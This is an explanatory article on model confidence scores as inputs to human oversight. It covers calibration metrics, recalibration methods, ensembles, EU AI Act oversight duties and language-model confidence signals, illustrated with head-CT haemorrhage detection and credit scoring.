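# Model confidence as an input to human oversight, and the limits of its calibration

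## Model confidence and its place in human oversight

Model confidence is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to a prediction, and it is meant to be the probability that the prediction is right. A model that screens head scans might label one scan "bleeding" at 93%, and a credit model might label an applicant "will repay" at 71%. Hospitals, banks and public agencies that use such models usually leave a person responsible for the outcome, but that person rarely has time to recheck every case. Confidence can help them choose which cases to check. How well this works depends on whether the numbers match how often the predictions are right, and on how people use them.

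Model confidence matters in cases such as bleeding inside the skull, where mortality can reach 40% within 30 days, particularly when the diagnosis comes late. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß et al., 2026) tested a Siemens Healthineers prototype on 2,960 head CT scans taken at the University Hospital of Würzburg between 2020 and 2022. The software missed 20 of the 314 scans with a bleed and raised 101 false alarms. An earlier version displayed only "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". The newer version adds a confidence score between 50% and 100%.

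### Three uses of the score

A radiologist can read the software's confidence score beside its finding. About a quarter of the software's alarms in Würzburg were false, so the words "suspected bleeding" alone leave considerable doubt about whether there is a bleed. A score of 97% ought to make the radiologist doubt the finding less than a score of 55%.

The hospital can also use the score to decide which scans a person looks at. Tombach and colleagues treated every scan that scored under a threshold as positive, which sends it to a human reader. They tried thresholds from 55% to 100% and settled on 60% as useful. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, in which the software handles confident positives and negatives by itself and experts receive the ambiguous scans in between.

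Finally, whoever is responsible for the whole system can pool the scores. If confidence averages 96% over a month but later checks find that only 90% of the predictions were right, the system has a problem that no single scan would have revealed.

These uses roughly match a common way of classifying human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who monitor and step in on exceptions, and people over the loop, who set objectives and review aggregate performance. The radiologist who reads a score next to a finding is in the loop. Someone on the loop can use a threshold to pick out exceptions, while someone over the loop can review pooled scores. In practice, one person may fill all three roles on the same day.

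*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of oversight in high-risk uses. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight requires people who monitor the system and can intervene, and its success is measured by whether harms become fewer and less severe. The paper's example is again bleeding on a head CT. The "task layer" consists of the software, the clinicians who use it and the hospital's protocols. The surrounding "oversight layer" includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the software's performance.

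The framework divides that outer layer into three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight works with aggregate data over days or weeks and leads to recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring in all three as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to act. The cues they list include "valid confidence estimates", unusual output patterns, and mismatches between the training data and the data in use. A cue helps only if the overseer has access to it, notices it and interprets it correctly. The framework rests on argument and four worked cases (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics) rather than on any measured drop in harm, so it is best read as a description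 of where confidence could inform oversight.

Often, users have no confidence estimate to go on. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that hospitals commonly leave radiology software unmonitored once it is in use, and that without a confidence estimate for each case, users have to tell good predictions from bad ones by themselves. Where an estimate is available, its usefulness depends mostly on whether it is valid, which is a statistical question.

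### Calibration and how to measure it

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. The Würzburg software got 2,839 of 2,960 scans right, or 95.9%. That sounds better than it is, because software that called every scan clear would have scored 89.4% while missing every bleed. Accuracy also describes the whole set of scans, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether the software is right about a particular scan.

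Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 80%, about 80% turn out right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the usual formal definition, which in slightly simpler notation reads

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the label the model chose, $Y$ is the true label and $C$ is the model's confidence in its choice. The idea is much older than machine learning, and its standard illustration is the weather forecast: of all the days with a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should be wet.

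A single prediction cannot be calibrated in this sense unless its confidence is 0 or 1. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a prediction with confidence 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Calibration is measured over a set of cases, and a model that is calibrated on one set may not be calibrated on another. Siemens trained the haemorrhage network on about 28,000 scan series in which 35% of the patients had a bleed, whereas about 10% of scans in Würzburg showed one, so scores that fit the training data may not fit the Würzburg scans. A model that is well calibrated overall can also be poorly calibrated for particular groups of people, since overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. This is part of why calibration does not settle questions of fairness.

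The definition above covers only the label the model chose. Stricter definitions also require the probabilities of all the other labels to match their frequencies. Those probabilities can matter in practice. Two models may both label a camera image "no creature" with the same confidence, while one puts most of the remaining probability on "person" and the other on "animal". A self-driving car might need to behave differently in the two cases.

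To check calibration, an analyst takes cases with known outcomes and sorts them into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the model was right less often than its scores implied.

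Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Pavlovic works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, using bins 0.2 wide. Three pictures have confidence above 0.8, with an average of 0.867, and the model got two of them right, a gap of 0.2. Four pictures in the next bin down average 0.688 with three right, a gap of 0.063, and the other two average 0.545 with one right, a gap of 0.045. Weighting these gaps by 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9 gives an ECE of about 0.104. Different bins would give a different ECE, which is one of several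 weaknesses that make it a poor guide to rare cases. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics.

### Two calibrated models, one of them useless for finding errors

Suppose two models make the same 1,000 predictions and get the same 915 right. Model A gives 900 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 855 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.60, and 60 of those are right. Model B gives all 1,000 a confidence of 0.915.

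Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because accuracy equals confidence in every bin. Model A's accuracy is 855/900 (0.95) in one bin and 60/100 (0.60) in the other, and Model B's is 915/1,000 (0.915) in its only bin. But if an overseer has time to review only 100 cases, with Model A she can review the 100 at 0.60 and find 40 of the 85 errors. Model B gives every case the same confidence, so she has to pick 100 at random and can expect to find eight or nine.

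What Model A has and Model B lacks is discrimination, the degree to which confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}}).$$

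The 915 right and 85 wrong predictions make 77,775 pairs. Under Model A the right prediction has the higher score in 34,200 of them and the two tie in 40,875, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. Under Model B every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. (Medical papers usually report a different AUC, for how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones. A test can do well on that and still give little warning of its own mistakes.)

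The Brier score takes in both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Model A scores 0.067 and Model B 0.078, so the Brier score does pick out the more useful model where ECE could not. But a single number that mixes two properties can also mislead. Add a Model C, which sorts the cases exactly as Model A does but is overconfident, with 0.99 where Model A gives 0.95 and 0.90 where Model A gives 0.60.

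| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 900 cases (855 right) | 0.95 | 0.915 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on 100 cases (60 right) | 0.60 | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Brier score | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Models B and C have nearly the same Brier score for opposite reasons. Model C is easy to fix by recalibration. Someone collects labelled cases, finds that a score of 0.99 corresponds to an observed frequency of 0.95 and a score of 0.90 to 0.60, and replaces each score with the observed frequency. This turns Model C into Model A. Recalibration can't do the same for Model B, because its scores don't separate more likely cases from less likely ones.

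*Knowing What You Know* (2026) tested how well a model's confidence predicted which of its outputs people would correct. The AUROC was 0.662. Recalibration fixed the calibration but raised the AUROC only to 0.672. A separate score, designed to estimate whether the model had the knowledge each case required, reached 0.845. A team whose confidence scores are poor at catching errors should therefore not expect recalibration to help much, even if the reliability diagram looks good afterwards.

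Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on how the scores are used. For a manager who wants to know how many errors to expect this month, Model B is as good as Model A because both imply 85 per thousand. Routing depends mainly on discrimination. Model C would route cases exactly as well as Model A if someone set the cut-off by rank ("review the lowest tenth"), but with a fixed cut-off such as "review everything under 0.8", it would send no cases for review. A radiologist who reads scores one at a time needs both properties, because the scores must vary from case to case and match the actual chance that the model is right.

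Even with Model A, 45 of the 85 errors are among the 900 cases at 0.95 confidence. This is consistent with good calibration, since a confidence of 0.95 means an expected one error in twenty, or 45 in 900 cases.

### Noise in the outcome and too little data

A model's confidence can be 0.60 for two reasons. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. Even a perfect model could not predict from the files which one would default. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the outcome. Alternatively, the model may have been trained on few applicants of this kind and failed to learn a pattern. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it.

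Two applicants can both appear on a loan officer's screen at 60% even though far more data supports one estimate than the other. If 600 of 1,000 past applicants similar to the first repaid, the estimate is 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.015, and the true rate very likely lies between 0.57 and 0.63. If 6 of 10 past applicants similar to the second repaid, the estimate is again 0.60, but the standard error is about 0.15 and the true rate could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.9.

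These two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Referring the case makes sense when data are sparse, because an experienced person may well know something the model does not. If the outcome itself is noisy, a second reader with the same file will be just as unsure, and only new information, such as another test or a later scan, will help. The Würzburg score merges a scan's closeness to the decision threshold and the model's internal uncertainty into one percentage, so a radiologist who sees 58% cannot tell which of the two lowered it.

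The labels that analysts treat as the truth are also noisy. Annotators often disagree about what an image shows, and Pavlovic describes proposals to calibrate against the spread of their votes instead of a single "correct" label. In the haemorrhage study, the reference was the radiologists' written report, and another radiologist took a second look only when the report and the software disagreed. Those second looks turned up 12 bleeds that the first readers had missed or not recorded. A bleed that both the report and the software missed would have counted as a correct negative. A model calibrated against such a reference is therefore calibrated to the radiologists' conclusions, including their mistakes.

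### What the EU AI Act requires

Human oversight is also becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, its general law on AI, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The requirements are to apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

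The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a related duty on accuracy. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their life, and their instructions for use must state their level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Neither article requires or mentions a confidence score. A provider might well offer one to help people interpret the output. If outputs scored at 80% were then correct only half the time, the score would be hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 14 to make correct interpretation possible, though this is an inference from general wording. The one figure the Act does require is declared accuracy. With that figure, much as with Model B, an overseer knows how many errors to expect but not which outputs are wrong.

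These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the application of both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, which include medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The amending regulation also allows the Commission to limit some of the duties for Annex I products where sector rules already give equal protection, so a haemorrhage detector might end up subject mainly to medical-device law.

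When the duties do apply, providers will have wide discretion over how to meet them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) read 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices of measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. She also ran an experiment that shows how much those choices can matter. Eight setups of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions by policy topic, with accuracies between 68.2% and 70.3%. A rule that sent every output with a confidence score under 0.99 to a person flagged 41.0% of outputs under one setup and 0.9% under another. An agency using either setup could truthfully claim that a human reviews the uncertain outputs. The 0.9% came from a setup in which the model wrote out its reasoning before the answer. Yorke warns that her procedure may have read that setup's scores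 from a point in the text before the final label, in which case they did not measure confidence in that label.

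## How a classifier produces a confidence score

Most classifiers for images and signals are neural networks. The network's last layer produces a raw score for each possible label, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. For example, a network that sorts head scans into "no bleed", "bleed" and "unreadable" might give one scan the scores 4, 1 and 0. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score, and a short formula turns the scores into probabilities.

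### From raw scores to a probability

The formula is called softmax. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is the score for label $k$. For the scores 4, 1 and 0 the powers are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these, 0.936, is the network's confidence in "no bleed".

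The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. Adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a gap of 3 between two labels always makes one about 20 times as probable as the other. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 widens the gaps and raises the confidence to 0.997. A network can therefore become much more confident without changing any predicted label, by scaling up its scores.

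Softmax only ensures that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Whether 93.6% of the scans with a confidence of 0.936 are really clear depends on how training set the scores.

### Why log loss should produce accurate probabilities

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, which for most classifiers is log loss (also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood). The log loss on one case is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true label. If the scan above is clear, the loss is $-\ln 0.936$, or 0.066. If it shows a bleed, the loss is $-\ln 0.047$, or about 3.07.

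Suppose 100 scans look the same to the network, and 70 of them are clear while 30 show a bleed. If the network gives all of them a probability $q$ of being clear, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

For an outcome with an observed frequency of 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.693 at a predicted probability of $q = 0.5$, 0.611 at $q = 0.7$, 0.765 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.389 at $q = 0.99$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is exactly at $q = 0.7$. In general, expected log loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, a result that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites as standard.

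"Expected" here means averaged over all the cases the network could be given, whereas training uses a limited sample. A large network can fit that sample so closely that it labels every training scan correctly. It can then separate the 30 exceptions from the other scans in the group of 100, instead of giving all 100 the same probability. The loss on each scan is now lowest when the true label has a probability of 1, and the network can get closer to 1 by making its scores larger. Doubling the scores from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) cuts the loss on a clear scan from 0.066 to 0.003.

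If a new scan with the same scores turns out to show a bleed, doubling the scores raises the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. Training can't correct for this because the classifier no longer makes any mistakes on the training set.

### Overconfident in 2017, often underconfident since

Guo and colleagues observed this when they trained a 110-layer ResNet network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate improved from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was learning to classify better at the expense of accurate probabilities. The finished network had an ECE of 12.7%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller and less accurate design from 1998.

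They also found that ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalization (a technique that makes training more stable), or weakened the penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have shown that these changes cause miscalibration, but the paper did a lot to establish the view that modern networks are overconfident.

That view no longer holds as a general rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, particularly those that did not use convolutions (filters that scan an image for local patterns). *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The three newer networks were underconfident: they were right more often than their scores implied.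 One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

Hekler and colleagues did not establish why, but their possible explanations include the design of the networks, the large image collections used to pretrain them, and training techniques that discourage extreme scores. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on four collections of medical images (breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans), where the convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, whether old or new.

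With results this mixed, a hospital can't tell from a network's age or type whether its scores are too high or too low. The hospital has to check the scores against its own cases.

### Three ways to recalibrate

If the scores are wrong, the usual remedy is recalibration, which leaves the network unchanged and fits a correction to its scores, using labelled cases held out from training.

The simplest version is temperature scaling. The analyst divides all the raw scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

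$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the scores stay at (4, 1, 0) and give a top probability of 0.936. At $T = 2$ they become (2, 0.5, 0) and the top probability drops to 0.736. The predicted label is still "no bleed", because dividing every score by the same positive number never changes which is highest. Temperatures above 1 reduce confidence and temperatures below 1 increase it.

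The analyst picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases, which takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is a single number. This adjustment cut ECE from 12.7% to 1.0% for the overconfident ResNet and from 9.4% to 1.6% for the underconfident ConvNeXt.

Platt scaling is older and deals with two labels, such as "bleed" and "no bleed". It takes the raw score $z$ for one of them and computes

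$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}},$$

where the analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on the held-out cases. The number $a$ works like an inverse temperature. The number $b$ shifts every score up or down, which helps if the model gives one label too much probability across the board. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the method works particularly well for support vector machines and boosted decision trees, two kinds of classifier whose scores tend to be distorted in an S-shape that this formula can undo.

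Isotonic regression assumes less about the shape of the error. It requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability, and it finds the step function that best fits the outcomes under that constraint. Suppose a model scores 200 held-out cases, 50 each at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and gets 29, 33, 31 and 42 of them right. The observed frequencies are 0.58, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.84. Because the third is lower than the second, isotonic regression pools those two groups, which have 64 correct out of 100. The corrected values are 0.58, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.84.

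### How much data recalibration needs, and what it can't fix

The drop from 0.66 to 0.62 in that example could easily be chance, since it is only two cases out of 50. Isotonic regression fits a separate value to every step, so with few cases it partly fits noise. Temperature scaling estimates only one number and Platt scaling estimates two, so they are safer with small samples, though they can't correct an error of an unusual shape.

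Guo and colleagues showed that a correction too flexible for the available data can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which mixes the raw scores of all labels together, has 10,100 numbers to estimate when there are 100 labels, and they had 5,000 held-out images. It raised the ResNet's ECE from 12.7% to 20.1%, whereas isotonic regression lowered it to 4.5% and temperature scaling to 1.0%. Hekler and colleagues saw a similar difference between large and small collections. More flexible methods, including a form of isotonic regression, did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more dependable on the medical images. The breast ultrasound collection had only 780 images, which leaves few for fitting a correction.

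The held-out cases must also be separate from the training data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) found that 36% of the test images in a popular brain-tumour collection had a near-duplicate among the training images. On the test images free of duplicates and shared patients, accuracy was 90.3% to 91.7%, compared with 94.5% to 95.6% on the full test set. Recalibrating on contaminated images would make the network look more accurate than it is, and the corrected scores would be too high. Asare avoided this by keeping all images of a patient, and all copies of an image, on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.

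Recalibration uses only the scores, so with two labels it gives every case with the same score the same corrected value, even when there is plenty of clean data. Suppose a score of 0.8 corresponds to a frequency of 0.9 at one hospital and 0.7 at another, with equally many cases from each. The pooled frequency is 0.8, so recalibration leaves the score unchanged, too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. Recalibration can also make scores worse when the cases in use differ from those used to fit it.

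Recalibration also changes the ranking of cases by confidence little, if at all. With two labels, Platt and temperature scaling keep all cases in the same order, and isotonic regression can only create ties, like the one between 0.7 and 0.8 above. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can reorder cases a little, because the top probability depends on all the scores. For example, the scores (2, 0, −10) and (2.7, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 0.88 before scaling, but at $T = 2$ they give 0.73 and 0.66. This reordering uses no new information about the case, so if confidence was poor at detecting errors, scaling is unlikely to make it good at it.

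### A comparison on 21 classifiers

Hospitals and banks also make many predictions from tables of data, such as lab results or loan files. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested recalibration on 21 classifiers for such data, using two-label tasks from the public benchmark TabArena. They split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and held back some of the training data to fit the correction. They compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression with three other methods, of which beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction did well. Beta calibration fits a curve with three adjustable numbers. Venn–Abers prediction, a relative of conformal prediction, runs isotonic regression twice, once for each label a new case might have.

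| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of runs where log loss improved | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | improved |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | not given | −3.7% |

Platt scaling helped on average, but in any single run it was about as likely to hurt as to help. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but slightly worsened log loss, probably because its lowest and highest steps can be at or very near 0 and 1. The Brier penalty for a single error at a probability of almost 1 is at most 1, whereas the log loss penalty has no upper limit.

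Classifiers also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Some of the strongest, including CatBoost and TabICL, ranked better on log loss without any correction. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that this is partly because the cases held back to fit the correction could not be used for training. A bank with a strong model and little data has to weigh the loss of training cases against any benefit from the correction.

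Their results also include a real-world version of Model B. One of the 21 "classifiers" ignored the case and always gave the overall frequency of each label. It ranked first on a measure of calibration error related to ECE, but far behind the best models on log loss.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of dozens of methods, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. They judged each method by how much it improved measures such as the Brier score, because these also worsen when a method damages the model's ability to separate the labels. Smooth curves did better than methods that sort scores into bins. Tasks with many labels needed methods built for many labels, and general-purpose machine-learning models corrected scores poorly. Together, the two benchmarks suggest starting with a smooth method that has few adjustable numbers, and checking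 on separate cases that it improves on the raw scores.

### Equally good models can disagree about one person

These methods all correct the scores of a single model. Another model that is equally accurate and well calibrated may give the same person a different score.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past applicants, with 250 in each of four groups. Of those with both a steady job and savings, 90% repaid, as did 70% of those with only a steady job, 70% of those with only savings, and 50% of those with neither. Model J uses only job status, and gives "will repay" a confidence of 0.8 for applicants with a steady job and 0.6 for the rest. Model S uses only savings, and gives 0.8 for applicants with savings and 0.6 for the rest. Both models are perfectly calibrated, are right 70% of the time, and rank right and wrong predictions equally well. But an applicant with a steady job and no savings gets 0.8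 from Model J and 0.6 from Model S. If the bank has a person review every application that scores below 0.75, her file will be reviewed only if the bank uses Model S.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measured how often such disagreements change the decision. Cavus trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets and kept those whose AUC, a measure of how well a model separates good from bad risks, was within 5% of the best. For each person in the test data, he counted how many of the other models reached a different decision from the best one, using a cut-off of 0.5. When the models' average confidence was above 0.90, they almost always agreed. For people near the cut-off, between 50% and 80% of the other models disagreed with the best one.

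Disagreement was also more common for people with the rarer outcome in each dataset. On average, 13.8% of the alternatives contradicted the best model for them, compared with 6.2% for everyone else. The 5% margin is generous. With a best AUC of 0.926, it admits models down to 0.879, so some of the disagreement comes from models that are worse. A stricter margin would probably give lower figures, though disagreement can persist even with no gap in performance, as with Models J and S.

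Recalibrating each model usually reduced the disagreement between them. With Platt scaling, disagreement for the rarer outcome fell to 8.4%. But in the two datasets with about 1,000 and 1,300 people, where the raw scores were already good, recalibration increased both ECE and disagreement. Cavus attributes this to the small number of cases available for fitting, between 200 and 264. He also warns that a lender could pick whichever recalibration method produces the decision it wants for particular applicants, while the overall statistics still look fine.

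### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian methods

To build an ensemble, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights. They run every case through all the copies and average the probabilities to get the prediction. The spread between the copies, which a bank running only one model cannot measure, indicates how much the answer depends on chance in training.

This spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, while each copy's own probability reflects noise in the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two parts add up exactly. If the copies give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar{p}$, then

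$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar{p})^2.$$

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. The first term on the right is the noise, and the second is the disagreement. Suppose five copies give one applicant 0.95, 0.90, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, and give another applicant 0.70 every time. Both applicants have an average of 0.70 and a total variance of 0.21. Disagreement accounts for 0.038 of the first applicant's variance and none of the second's.

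Five copies take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. They also share a design and a training set, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it needs only one round of training. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which keeps the network from relying too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same case through the network many times with different units missing, and average the results. They again treat the variation between runs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. However, every prediction needs many runs, and the amount of variation depends on the share of units the engineers choose to switch off.

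Both methods approximate a Bayesian calculation. A Bayesian would consider every possible setting $w$ of the network's weights, judge how plausible each one is given the training data $D$, and average their predictions accordingly:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

In principle, this integral over weight settings covers both kinds of uncertainty. But no one can compute it exactly for a network with millions of weights, and the result depends on prior assumptions about the weights that are hard to justify. An ensemble replaces the integral with an average over a handful of weight settings. An ordinary network uses just one setting, so its softmax score can represent noise in the outcome but not doubt about the weights.

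### Do the more expensive methods pay off?

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared these methods on photoplethysmography, the optical pulse measurement used in smartwatches and finger clips. One of the tasks was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 25-second recordings made at the wrist. The test set held about 15,400 recordings, 37% of them with the condition. The results for the larger of their two networks were:

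| Method | ECE | Right on recordings without fibrillation | Right on recordings with fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.098 | 86% | 64% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.087 | 83% | 69% |
| Ensemble | 0.074 | 88% | 61% |
| Ensemble + temperature scaling | 0.075 | 88% | 61% |
| Ensemble + isotonic regression | 0.050 | 95% | 46% |

The ensemble and dropout both improved on the single network's ECE, including with the smaller network, where dropout did slightly better than the ensemble. The test recordings came from only 24 people, five of them without fibrillation, so differences this small could easily change with other patients.

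The ensemble with isotonic regression has the best ECE, but it missed more than half of the recordings with fibrillation. Temperature scaling never changes a label because it leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5, whereas isotonic regression can move a recording from just above the cut-off to just below it, and here it moved many. The ensemble still separated recordings with and without fibrillation almost as well as before (its AUC went from 0.86 to 0.85), so a clinic could recover most of the lost detections by lowering the cut-off. However, the clinic would first have to notice the missed detections, which it could not do from the improved ECE.

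Bench and colleagues also calculated ECE separately for recordings with and without fibrillation. The plain ensemble scored 0.186 with the condition and 0.013 without, and isotonic regression raised these figures to 0.264 and 0.182. They conclude that the correction favours overall reliability over reliability within each group. The separate figures can mislead, because a clinician reading a score doesn't yet know which group the patient is in. A model that labelled every recording "no fibrillation" at 63% would be perfectly calibrated on this test set, but off by 0.63 in one group and 0.37 in the other. The fall in detections from 61% to 46% is a clearer warning about the correction.

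## How a language model states its confidence

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the softmax score of the chosen label is an obvious measure of its confidence. A large language model writes text and can word the same answer in many ways, so it has no equally obvious measure. Researchers use four main signals to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Two require the model's internal probabilities, and the other two need only its text.

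### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the answer $a$.

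Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. The model gives "George" a probability of 0.52 as the first token and "Eliot" 0.96 as the second, so "George Eliot" has a probability of about 0.50. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, and the model gives that name another 0.30. The two names for the right author total 0.80, but the answer the model gives has only 0.50. The product of the token probabilities measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, which can differ from how likely they are to be true. The product also shrinks as the answer gets longer, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36 even if the sentence is correct.

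Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. For open questions, some analysts compute the entropy of only the first token's distribution, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written "so the author must be Jane Austen", the final answer "Jane Austen" has a probability close to 1. That high probability shows only that the answer fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

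Companies often don't give customers the token probabilities of their best models, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues point out in *Confidence Bench* (2026). A hospital or bank that rents such a model may therefore be unable to use these probabilities as a signal of confidence.

### The probability of "this answer is true"

The analyst can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" gets 0.08, with the rest on other tokens, the confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made this method well known in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

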